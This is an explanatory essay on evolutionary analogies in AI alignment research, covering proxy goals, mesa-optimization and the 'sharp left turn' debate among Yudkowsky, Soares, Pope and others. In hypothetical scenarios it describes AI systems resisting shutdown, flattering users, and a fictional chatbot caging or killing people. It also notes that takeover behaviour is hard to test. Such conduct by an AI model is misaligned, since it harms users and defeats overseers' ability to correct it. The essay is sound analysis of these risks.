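# Evolutionary analogies in AI alignment: human origins, chimpanzees and parental care

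## Three comparisons between evolution and AI, and the terms they use

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than people at almost everything. Nobody has yet observed such a system, so researchers often argue from biology, and three comparisons recur. Natural selection produced humans, but humans do not spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, and humans now decide how much forest chimpanzees have left. A human mother spends years serving a baby who is far less capable than she is. People who write about AI risk use the first two comparisons as warnings and the third mostly as a reason for hope.

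| Comparison | What stands for the AI | What stands for people | Conclusion its holders draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution producing humans | Humans, with the goals their brains pursue | Natural selection, in the position of the developers | A system can come out of training with goals other than the one that training scored |
| Humans beside chimpanzees | Humans | Chimpanzees | The more capable party ends up deciding what happens to the less capable one |
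| A mother with her baby | The mother | The baby | A more capable party can serve a less capable one if it cares, so developers should build care into AI |

The comparison in the first row is odd because it puts evolution, which has no wishes or plans, in the place of developers, who have both. People who use the comparison think it holds despite this difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they guess that a superintelligence would inherit "a variety of messy and mistargeted goals" from the way its developers trained it.

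The chimpanzee comparison is about power, not training. It becomes a warning about AI only if we also assume that the more capable party wants something other than what the weaker one needs.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton compared humans and AI to a baby and its mother. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He therefore wants developers to stop trying to dominate such systems and instead give them "maternal instincts". He said a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

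### Terms from biology and from machine learning

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving descendants become more common. For example, rabbits with slightly better hearing escape more foxes and leave more young, which inherit the better hearing. After enough generations, most rabbits hear well. This process involves no foresight. People who write that evolution "wanted" or "designed" something are using shorthand for which variants left descendants over many generations.

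Selection tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's genetic success through its own offspring plus its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene by recent common descent. It is one half for a parent and child or for full siblings. So a woman who has two children, and whose help lets her sister raise one extra child, has an inclusive fitness of 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5.

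A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, arranged in layers and loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a number called a weight, which sets its strength, and the weights largely determine what the network does with an input. Developers start with more or less arbitrary weights and use a training procedure to change them, rather than setting them by hand.

That procedure is usually some form of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces measured error. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures the error as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position on it. Somebody in total darkness who wants to reach low ground can put down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. In symbols, with J for the error, θ for a weight and ε for a small number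 that sets the step size (the "learning rate"), each step is

new θ = old θ − ε × (slope of J with respect to θ).

The same rule applies to every weight at once. If ε is small enough, the error goes down. The ball may still settle in a local dip rather than at the lowest point.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want and penalising those they do not. The reward is a number, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places reinforcement learning in the second of two main training stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In the second, post-training, developers refine the model, and the reward may come from human ratings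 or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

A training target is whatever a training process scores and reinforces. It is distinct from what the trained system ends up pursuing, if anything, and the comparison with human evolution is about the possible gap between the two. In that comparison, inclusive genetic fitness corresponds to the training target. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower sense fits the comparison with evolution better because only one party there has the developer's role.

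### Genomes, brains and networks

Human evolution works on two levels. On the upper level, natural selection acts on genomes. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, puts the human genome at about 3 billion DNA bases, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The genome is too small to hold a finished adult mind, so it instead directs the growth of a brain, including the circuits that make sugar taste good and injury hurt. On the lower level, that brain learns from a person's experiences over a lifetime. Selection can change only how common various genes are. Those genes bias how later brains grow, but selection never adjusts individual connections between neurons.

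The two levels run at very different speeds. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope, a critic of the analogy, gives a deliberately cautious estimate: if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes a single step. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes each inner learner as starting from scratch, taking its billions of steps and then disappearing. What a person learns reaches the next generation only if someone else picks it up through teaching or imitation.

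Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave alignment researchers terms for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. When one optimizer produces another, they call the first the base optimizer and the second a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Their example of a base optimizer is evolution. Most of what evolution produces is not a mesa-optimizer. A plant, for example, follows rules already set by natural selection and is not trying to achieve anything. Human brains do search and plan, but their objective is not to make their owners' genes more common, which is why a person can decide to have no children.

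When the analogy is applied to AI, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the trained network corresponds to the brain. The genome has no counterpart, because gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. Each step starts with the network produced by the previous step, which keeps everything it has learned so far.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* instead compares gradient descent to the breeding of dogs from wolves, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they select for. It also considers learning within a single human brain, which, like gradient descent, makes many small, directed changes to one continuing system. In this second comparison, the reward that developers choose corresponds to the likes and dislikes that genes wire into a brain, and inclusive genetic fitness plays no part.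 Much of the disagreement about the human-evolution comparison is about which of these mappings to use.

### One round of selection against one gradient step

To illustrate the mechanical difference, suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each 0.1 away from its best value, some too high and some too low. If the error is the sum of the squared distances, it starts at 1,000 × 0.1² = 10.

We start with selection, making ten copies of the network and nudging every weight in each copy by 0.005, up or down at random. In an average copy, 500 nudges go the right way and 500 the wrong way. The number of right nudges typically varies by about 16 in either direction, and the luckiest of ten copies typically has about 524. Its error is 524 × 0.095² + 476 × 0.105², or roughly 9.98. We keep that copy, discard the other nine, and repeat.

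Gradient descent uses the slope of the error with respect to each weight. Here the slope is twice the weight's distance from its best value, or 0.2, and its sign shows which side of that value the weight is on. With a learning rate of 0.025, each weight moves by 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005. This is the same size as the nudges in the ten copies, but now all 1,000 weights move in the right direction. The error falls to 1,000 × 0.095², or about 9.03. Selection would need about forty rounds, and four hundred copies in total, to reduce the error as much as this one step.

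Selection falls further behind gradient descent as the network grows. With only two weights, each copy has a one-in-four chance of getting both nudges right, and ten copies will include a perfect one about 94 per cent of the time, so selection does nearly as well as gradient descent. With 1,000 weights, selection has practically no chance of producing a perfect copy, and large AI models have billions or trillions of weights. Picking one copy out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while the gradient supplies a separate direction for every weight. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about real evolution and AI training. They argue that selection on early humans and their relatives could take in only a handful of bits per generation, and that gradient descent can learn far more from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes in genes in a thousand generations.

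The toy example makes gradient descent look somewhat better than it is. In a real network, the best value of one weight depends on all the others, and developers estimate the slopes from a small sample of the data at each step. Gradient descent also works within a structure that engineers have fixed in advance, whereas selection can by chance produce whole new ways of building an organism. The human-evolution comparison relies on something the two processes do share. Both, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", and neither involves inspecting the goals of what it produces.

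### How to test an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case (the source), points out ways in which another case (the target) resembles it, and concludes that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. Philosophers have mostly stopped judging such arguments by counting resemblances, for reasons that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains with examples.

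One example comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, so the two domains match formally. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of equal length do too.

The other concerns Mars. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so this additional resemblance makes life less likely on present-day Mars than on the ancient planet.

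An argument from analogy depends on the connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature in question. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that connection to be causal. This is a little too strict as a general rule. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and correctly predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, without knowing what caused what. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection of some kind in the source, reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between two compared cases that bears on the conclusion drawn from the comparison. For example, brains are wet and computer chips are dry, but this difference is a disanalogy only if wetness had something to do with the outcome.

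Each comparison with AI concerns what causes an outcome, so the test is whether the two cases share that cause. If humans ended up with goals other than genetic fitness because selection acted only on behaviour, AI training shares the cause, but if the reason is that selection had to work through a small genome, it does not. The chimpanzee comparison depends on whether individual cleverness or something else gave humans their advantage over chimpanzees, and whether an AI system would have it too. The comparison with mothers depends on what makes them care for their offspring. Biologists explain this largely by shared genes (Hamilton's rule states when selection favours such care), and an AI system shares no genes with anyone.

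How strong the shared cause must be also depends on what the argument is meant to establish. Some analogies are meant to support a probability estimate, and others only to show that an idea deserves serious consideration. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They offered it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, because an optimizer has at least once produced another optimizer with a different objective. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but estimating how likely it is in AI training requires a much closer match between the causes.

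## The case that human evolution warns about AI goals

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that a mismatch between what training rewards and what the trained system wants is the usual result, not just a possible one. In their view, the mismatch does little harm while the system has few options, and it becomes visible only when the system is clever enough to get what it wants in new ways.

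### From a possibility to a prediction

Yudkowsky made a similar argument as early as 2007, in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. He pointed out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, although selection had favoured it in every generation of human ancestors. People feel sexual pleasure whether or not the sex could lead to a child, so when they invented condoms, they had no instinctive aversion to them.

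In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues restated the problem for machine learning with a toy example. An AI system is trained to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red. A system whose goal is to reach doors earns the same reward as one whose goal is to reach red things, so the reward does not favour either goal. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, a system with the second goal will head for the red objects as skilfully as before.

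The switch to blue doors is a distribution shift, a change from the conditions that shaped a system to new ones. Wanting red things is a proxy goal, a goal that correlated with the training target in the original environment but may not elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that this might happen in advanced AI systems. By 2022, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares, its president, were predicting that it would. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI more capable than people, Yudkowsky based the prediction on a difference between beliefs and goals. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a goal that scores well in training and would do terrible harm elsewhere produces no error to correct. He wrote that this is the abstract reason why human abilities extended as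 far as Moon landings while human motives lost their tie to reproduction.

Soares named this idea the "sharp left turn" in a post of the same year. The conjecture is that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to new domains but its intended goals will not. Soares imagined a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly improve. Its learned reasoning still works, because the same rules of good reasoning apply everywhere, but it no longer accepts removal, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal and a more capable system will notice this. Soares did not assume that the AI would rewrite itself to become smarter, since people overtook chimpanzees without doing so.

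In Yudkowsky's account, an observer of human history would have had little warning that people's motives could separate from reproduction. He dates the rise of modern humans to about 50,000 years ago and farming to some 40,000 years later, and even farming did not cause that separation. Mass-produced contraceptives appeared only in the last 200 years or so, 0.4 per cent of the period. At any time before that, the observer would have found people eating, mating and raising children much as selection favoured.

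This makes the conjecture hard to test. Soares admitted that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available. He does not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing an AI pass certain levels of ability without any such turn perhaps could too.

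### How sweetness and sex parted from fitness

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest version of the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of their 2025 book, and in its online supplement.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts with the example of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the habit spread. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to live until spring and have young. Planning might even work better than the habit, since the few studies of the subject find that squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70 per cent of the nuts they hide. But such a plan needs a brain that understands how winter, hunger and mating connect, and squirrels had to survive winters without one. An urge to hide nuts needs a much simpler brain. The urge appeared first, and selection can act only on variants that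 have appeared.

Human appetite began the same way. Making people want nutrition itself would have required genes that build a concept of nutrition, link it to the look and taste of foods, and connect the result to desire. Connecting sweet taste to an existing reward system was much easier. This worked for foragers because their sweet foods were mostly ripe fruit and honey, so sweetness was a good proxy for calories, which helped them survive and have children.

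A forager who wanted sweetness would have raided the same beehives as one who wanted calories. Chemistry later made it possible to get sweetness almost without calories. Manufacturers make the sweetener sucralose from sugar by replacing three small groups of atoms in each molecule with chlorine. It is about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, but the body gets almost no energy from it. People buy diet drinks knowing that they have no calories, and often for that reason, which shows that they want the sweetness and not the calories.

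Sucralose shows what people want, but not that wanting it reduces their fitness. Someone in a rich country who replaces sugar with sucralose may well end up healthier and have no fewer children. Soares's examples of Oreos, Doritos and fast food support that part of the argument better, because these foods lead people to eat badly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described a small difference between what people pursued and what their evolutionary "training" favoured, which a technological upgrade turned into a large one.

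Contraception is a clearer example because it affects births directly. Selection favoured people who desired sex, and for most of history that desire was enough to produce children, so a separate desire to conceive would have added little. Hundreds of millions of people now use modern contraceptives to have sex without conceiving. Understanding why the desire for sex evolved has not stopped them, and even biologists who study fitness use contraceptives. This matters most for AI because a very capable system will understand what its developers wanted, but if people are any guide, that understanding will not make the system want it too.

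On another page of the supplement, about why an AI might not pursue its training target, Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that sperm and egg banks offer people the chance of hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone takes it. They once ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar for a being to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million babies. Only about 51 per cent of some 1,500 respondents said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, but the figure should be about twice that, since an ordinary child gets only 23 of a parent's 46 chromosomes. They advise against taking the poll very seriously, and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample of people in general.

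Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between what humans want and genetic fitness to grow. *A lot of people want kids* describes a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery to prevent every illness. They think most parents would eventually want it for their children, although it would end their genetic line. There is a separate dispute about whether humans have done badly at genetic fitness so far, given that there are now more than eight billion of them.

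The weakest part of the story is the claim that nobody could have predicted the outcome. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as saying that a taste for ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception would have been very hard to predict. *The Standard Analogy*, Zack Davis's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains a good reply. The optimist thinks that aliens watching early humans could have worked out that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. That is plausible, at least in outline, though the aliens would first have to find out that foragers wanted sweetness rather than calories, which they could not learn from watching foragers eat. The pessimist answers that sufficiently competent aliens could also predict what today's language models will come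 to care about, and that people cannot.

### From a sweet tooth to a chatbot

Suppose developers train a robot to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours, and any of these drives would lead it to paint the barn. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a mixture of such drives. They think chatbots have already acquired one such drive. Training often reinforced models for flattering users, and some went on to flatter people who were losing touch with reality.

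Their supplement contains two separate explanations for this. The first, as in the squirrel example, is that a crude drive is easier to find than a plan based on understanding. This explanation is weaker for a system that already has the relevant concepts when training shapes its goals. The second is that the training data are ambiguous. "Do what helps the person" and "do what makes the person say it helped" earn the same score on most examples, just as seeking doors and seeking red things did in the maze. Even if a system understood the difference perfectly, the score would not favour the goal its developers intended.

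Chapter 4 follows a fictional chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises Mink's possible futures as a superintelligence in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Complications | What Mink does | Parallel in nature |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cages people and forces them to chat all day and express delight | None |
| One minor | Kills everyone and talks to artificial partners instead | Men who prefer anime characters to real women |
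| One modest | Has artificial partners send it odd strings of text, which set off its sense of engagement more strongly than real chat does | Opioids |
| One big | Seeks out angry partners rather than happy ones | The peacock's tail |

In the first row, Mink's goal exactly matches its training target, but people still end up in cages. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of outer alignment, which means matching the training target to what the developers intend. Inner alignment means matching the system's own goal to the training target. Human evolution bears only on inner alignment, because natural selection had no intentions for its target to match. The comparison therefore applies only to the other three rows.

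### Gillen's reconstruction of the chapter

Readers disagree about how the chapter's argument leads from a taste for sucralose to human extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the evolution analogy in a review of the book. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had left out most of the argument, which Gillen reconstructed roughly as follows.

1. The link between a training environment and the preferences that come out of it is complicated, and nobody understands it well.
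2. Some of the complications are hard to spot.
3. Some are hard to patch.
4. Some affect behaviour only after a great deal of deliberation and learning, some only after an AI has reflected on itself and corrected itself, and some only after AIs have built new AIs.

Premise 1 alone shows only that alignment is not trivial and that fools should not attempt it. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that they would be warning only about fools if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions. Premises 1 to 3 together imply that alignment is moderately hard or worse, depending on how difficult the worst complications are to detect and fix. Yudkowsky and Soares need premise 4 to conclude that nobody could realistically remove every complication with anything like current understanding.

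The human case directly supports premise 1. It also somewhat supports premise 2, because the two foragers at the beehive behave identically. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* makes the same point about AI. In typical cases, a system that deeply wants to help acts the same as one with stranger drives that happen to align with helpfulness, so we can distinguish them only in unusual cases.

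One reply to Gillen goes further and argues that developers cannot recreate the most important unusual case in a test. Humans gained the power to remake a world they could once barely alter. To test how an AI would respond to the same change, developers would have to convince it that it could take over. That would be like asking someone to behave as they would if they were emperor of the galaxy, because the subject would not believe the scenario.

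Human evolution gives much less support to premise 3. Nobody was trying to correct human motives so that they matched what natural selection favored, and Gillen notes that chapter 4 does not argue for this premise. Contraception is relevant to premise 4 because it shows that a mismatch can appear late, but nothing in human evolution corresponds to AIs building new AIs. A reader can therefore accept the book's examples about sweetness and sex and still reject its conclusion. MacAskill lists things that AI developers can do and natural selection could not. His objection is strongest when read as a challenge to premises 2 and 3, and Gillen allows that reading.

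Another reader doubted that many people would find this structure in the book without help. This reader objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never carefully explain how a claim about a single training run carries over to a project in which people examine the results and make changes. Gillen did not remember such an explanation either, but thought a book for the general public could do without one. The omission may be harmless for that audience, but it matters more for judging the argument, because alignment researchers mostly examine results and make changes.

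### The argument without evolution

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, also answered MacAskill in 2025. He said the book uses evolution to illustrate one specific point, that the link between a training target and the final goal of a much smarter mind is complicated and depends on accidents of that mind's development. He denied that the book infers from evolution's failure to align humans that humans will fail to align AI. Researchers happened to notice the problem through evolution, he said, but he thinks the point follows from first principles, and he restated the case without any biology.

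His version starts from the claim that optimising a system for success tends to produce a mind full of complex internal forces, which balance one another where the system does well in training. The supplement similarly describes a chatbot's politeness as a balance among mechanisms nobody has identified. A smarter system in a different environment may settle into a different balance.

Bensinger then argues that existing AI systems show many signs of such forces, including strange drives that persist even when companies try hard to make their models normal. Finally, he says that the companies' fixes hide problems without reaching their causes. For example, a developer may carefully train a model to stay within limits in English, then see those limits fail when a user switches to Portuguese. He therefore thinks the comparison shows what kind of problem alignment is, as well as how hard it is.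 Shallow fixes that look convincing are easy to find, and he expects them to fail under pressure.

An advantage of this version is that experiments can provide evidence for or against two of its three claims, which are about systems researchers can examine. But it leaves out humans, the only example of a mind that became generally intelligent and then used its intelligence to get around its training target. Its conclusion about much stronger systems therefore rests on extrapolation from weaker ones.

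Most readers outside MIRI thought evolution mattered more to the book than Bensinger allows. Alexander calls it the central metaphor. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says the book "leans heavily" on it. The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* treats the analogy as the support Yudkowsky and Soares offer for their main thesis, and criticizes their arguments as not rooted in evidence. Bensinger is right that the argument can be made without evolution, but much of chapter 4's persuasive force comes from the analogy.

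### How much one case can show

Yudkowsky also writes in the MIRI list that humans are "the only case we know about" in which an outer optimising process produced a general intelligence, and that humans did not adopt that process's goal. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent passes far more information to the system it trains than evolution does. He thinks people who say this give great weight to examples in which no general intelligence emerged, and little to the one in which it did.

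In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist uses human evolution as a counterexample to the assumption that a system trained on a reward will end up pursuing that reward. The optimist readily agrees that the assumption is "a really dumb idea". She thinks people can learn which kinds of training produce which goals, and choose accordingly. Human evolution does not refute this view, because nobody was choosing how evolution shaped human goals.

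One case is much worse at establishing how often something happens. Suppose somebody starts by treating every rate of mismatched goals from such processes, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. They would then put the chance of a mismatch in the next case at one half. After one mismatch in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession raises that estimate to (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two thirds. Ten mismatches in ten trials would raise it to eleven twelfths. Two thirds is alarming if a mismatch could kill everyone, but it is well below the 95 to 99 per cent that Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives as MIRI's apparent estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. That outcome would also require other steps besides a mismatch.

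Even the two-thirds figure depends on treating AI training and human evolution as two draws from the same population. Someone could instead count every child who grows up under the influence of parents and teachers as a case of intelligence developing, which would give billions of cases with mixed results. Someone else could count only systems trained by gradient descent, which would exclude humans altogether. Counting each human drive separately doesn't help much either, because the appetites for sugar, sex and status are far from independent trials. They came out of the same process and met the same change of environment.

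A single case is more useful when people understand why it turned out as it did. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, engineers worked out how the wind had twisted its deck and could then look for the same weakness in other bridges. The proxy-goal argument offers this kind of explanation for human motives, and its value as a forecast depends on how much of the explanation applies to AI. One researcher replied to Soares that any alignment method that works will exploit some difference between AI training and human evolution. The human example does not help identify those methods.

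## The case that AI training differs too much from evolution

Quintin Pope made the most detailed version of this case in a 2023 essay, which won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He argues against two claims. The first is that an AI's abilities might jump, as human abilities did when we went from stone tools to spacecraft in a short time by evolutionary standards. The second is that an AI might end up wanting things its developers did not intend, just as humans ended up wanting things other than genetic fitness. Pope rejects both because he thinks AI training has nothing much like the two-level process through which selection shaped humans. His argument works better against the first claim than against the second.

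### Learning that died with the learner

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species, in which whatever each animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Because brains learn far faster than selection changes genomes, nearly all the learning animals did over hundreds of millions of years was wasted.

Humans preserve some of what they learn through cumulative culture, in which each generation passes on knowledge and skills and adds to them. A brain makes an estimated 1.2 billion updates per generation. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, about 120,000 of those updates remain. Pope's round figure, that culture advances 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, comes from this calculation.

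On this account, brains improved smoothly, with no need for a sudden jump in individual intelligence. The improvement made little difference until learning could accumulate across generations, when its effect became enormous. The leap was also a one-off, because a species can begin to accumulate learning only once.

Gradient descent already retains what a model has learned, because each step builds on the last. Developers usually train new models from scratch, but each leading model also uses several times more computing than the one before. If each used ten times as much, recovering the computing used for all earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the newest one. Those earlier training runs are therefore nothing like an untapped reserve a billion times larger than what developers already use.

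Pope lists what a developer would have to do to get a leap with the same cause as the human one:

1. Deliberately build an inner learner, and a very obvious one, whose own training signal makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it roughly billions of times more optimising power than the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

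In humans, the inner learner is the brain. It learns from pleasure, pain and its own mistaken predictions, none of which refer to genetic fitness, and selection does not correct people while they are learning the wrong thing. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, even one who cared only about how capable the AI was. Researchers have tried two-level training on a small scale. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on its inner level as on its outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner level.

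He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because the clowns used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to worry about fuel tanks exploding, but they can learn nothing about that risk from the clowns' cars.

### Kulveit's objection to the history

Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasting AI if we understand why humans leapt ahead and if that mechanism is absent from AI development. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit denies the first condition, calling Pope's historical account something between speculative and wrong.

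Animals have many ways of passing on what they have learned or built. Young birds and mammals imitate their parents, a mother's hormones prepare her offspring for the conditions she has met, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when it makes a hand movement and when it watches another monkey make the same one, which looks like a dedicated mechanism for imitation. Kulveit finds it suspicious that evolution would repeatedly find ways around the genetic bottleneck and yet leave enormous gains from doing so unexploited. If getting past the bottleneck were enough to produce civilisation, other species that learn a lot from their parents should have built civilisations too.

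He offers several other candidates for the cause. Ideas may have begun to spread like an infection, with each one copied to more than one new person on average, which would have started a second evolutionary process in human brains. People may have needed ever larger brains to outwit one another, or they may have bred aggression out of themselves and so become able to cooperate in large groups. Fire let them spend less energy on digestion. The traits of living people don't show which explanation is right, because those traits may have evolved after the leap. Children today absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but selection had some ten thousand generations in a world already shaped by culture to produce that ability, so it may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but nobody attributes this to an unused capacity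 for harmlessness in their ancestors.

Kulveit also describes a fantasy world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes the reciter much fitter. The inhabitants might have been able to memorise 128 bits and pass them on by speech for ages before somebody stumbled on the right string, but everything would change once somebody did. If human culture began in anything like this way, he thinks any lesson for AI would be to expect sudden jumps.

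Some of Pope's readers suggested a repair based on whether each generation passes on more than it received. Lions don't do this, since a cub learns to hunt by watching older lions and its own cubs later learn much the same thing from it. People can pass on much more because they can describe a fight with a lion without having to fight one. This repair preserves the fact Pope most needs, which is that human knowledge accumulated, unlike that of lions. But it doesn't explain why the accumulation began. A small change that carried our ancestors over a threshold would fit the facts as well as a large increase in how much they could transmit, and thresholds could also occur in AI. Kulveit's objection therefore weakens Pope's claim to have explained the leap. It provides no positive evidence that AI will leap, and Kulveit is himself sceptical of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution in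 either direction.

### How much the human leap tells us

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the inference from evolution to AI risk in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (Mowshowitz, 2023). He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who learned of such a past would surely worry less about AI, so the past we actually had must be a reason to worry more.

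In a long reply, Pope compared how likely the human leap was if general factors make learning systems leap with how likely it was if there are no such factors. On Pope's reading, Soares treats the first probability as close to 1 and the second as close to 0, which would make the leap strong evidence for such factors. Pope thinks both are close to 1, because humans would have leapt anyway once culture preserved learning that had previously been wasted.

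How much the leap should raise someone's estimate depends on how likely it was without the general factors. To use invented numbers, someone might start out giving those factors a 20 per cent chance. If the leap was certain with them and only 5 per cent likely without them, learning of it raises the estimate to 83 per cent. If it was certain either way, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. Someone persuaded by Kulveit might give Pope's account even odds of being right, and would end up at about 32 per cent.

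The same arithmetic greatly weakens Mowshowitz's argument from an imagined past in which humans made no leap. He is right that if the absence of a leap would lower an estimate, its presence must raise it, but the two changes can differ greatly in size. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that humans would leap might lower an estimate of 20 per cent to zero on learning that they had not, but would raise it only to 20.2 per cent on learning that they had. Pope made a similar point, saying that the imagined past is close to impossible and would have contradicted nearly all his models. Mowshowitz then granted that if the leap was bound to happen, there is no point in citing it, and people should discuss the mechanisms directly. He thinks evolution comes up so often because most people would not find those mechanisms obvious without the example.

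Pope and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how close a parallel has to be. Pope allows that evolution and AI development share some causes, but says these causes sit in different structures and so have different effects. For example, in both cases a stronger optimiser running for longer makes more progress. In AI, this is a reason to expect existing trends to continue. In human evolution, culture also suddenly released about a billion times more effective optimisation, so the same fact is a reason to expect an explosion of progress. Learning about that explosion therefore gives us no new evidence about AI trends. Mowshowitz replied that almost any two cases differ in their causal structure, so this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That reply is too hasty, because an argument from a past case can hold despite many differences but fails if the cases differ in what produced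 the outcome, and Pope has at least a plausible candidate for such a difference.

Mowshowitz's objections to the three conditions were stronger. A dangerous inner learner would be just as dangerous if nobody had built it deliberately, and he sees no reason why it would need billions of times the power of the outer process when being better at the relevant tasks would be enough. As for supervision, selection has never stopped acting on culture. Celibate religious communities, for instance, stayed small because they produced no children. But selection became too slow to control culture. Pope replied that he had listed only what it would take to repeat the human leap *for the same reasons*, and that he never meant the list to cover misalignment in general. This is a fair reading of his essay, but it means that a developer who meets none of the conditions has avoided only one route to a sudden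 jump.

### Other routes to a sudden jump

Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast. AI systems could start doing AI research and building better successors, or they could collect new data to train on. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would unlock capacity that had been going unused. He also expects researchers to be able to study both in advance, and existing alignment methods to mostly keep working. To support the last point, he paired each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent capability advances and said he expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings, even though the researchers behind those advances had not been trying to avoid one.

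Mowshowitz thinks both processes are much more like human culture than Pope does. He compares an AI that helps train its successors to people working out how to teach other people. Culture, he notes, took tens of thousands of years to produce farming, then farming civilisation lasted for millennia, industrial civilisation for centuries and the information age for decades. If AI researchers running at machine speed needed only years or months for the next stage, he would count that as a sharp left turn. He gives the 88 pairings little weight because all the systems involved had similar abilities, and the worry is about what happens when abilities grow. Pope replies that a sharp left turn also requires alignment to break down as abilities spread, which fast progress alone does not cause.

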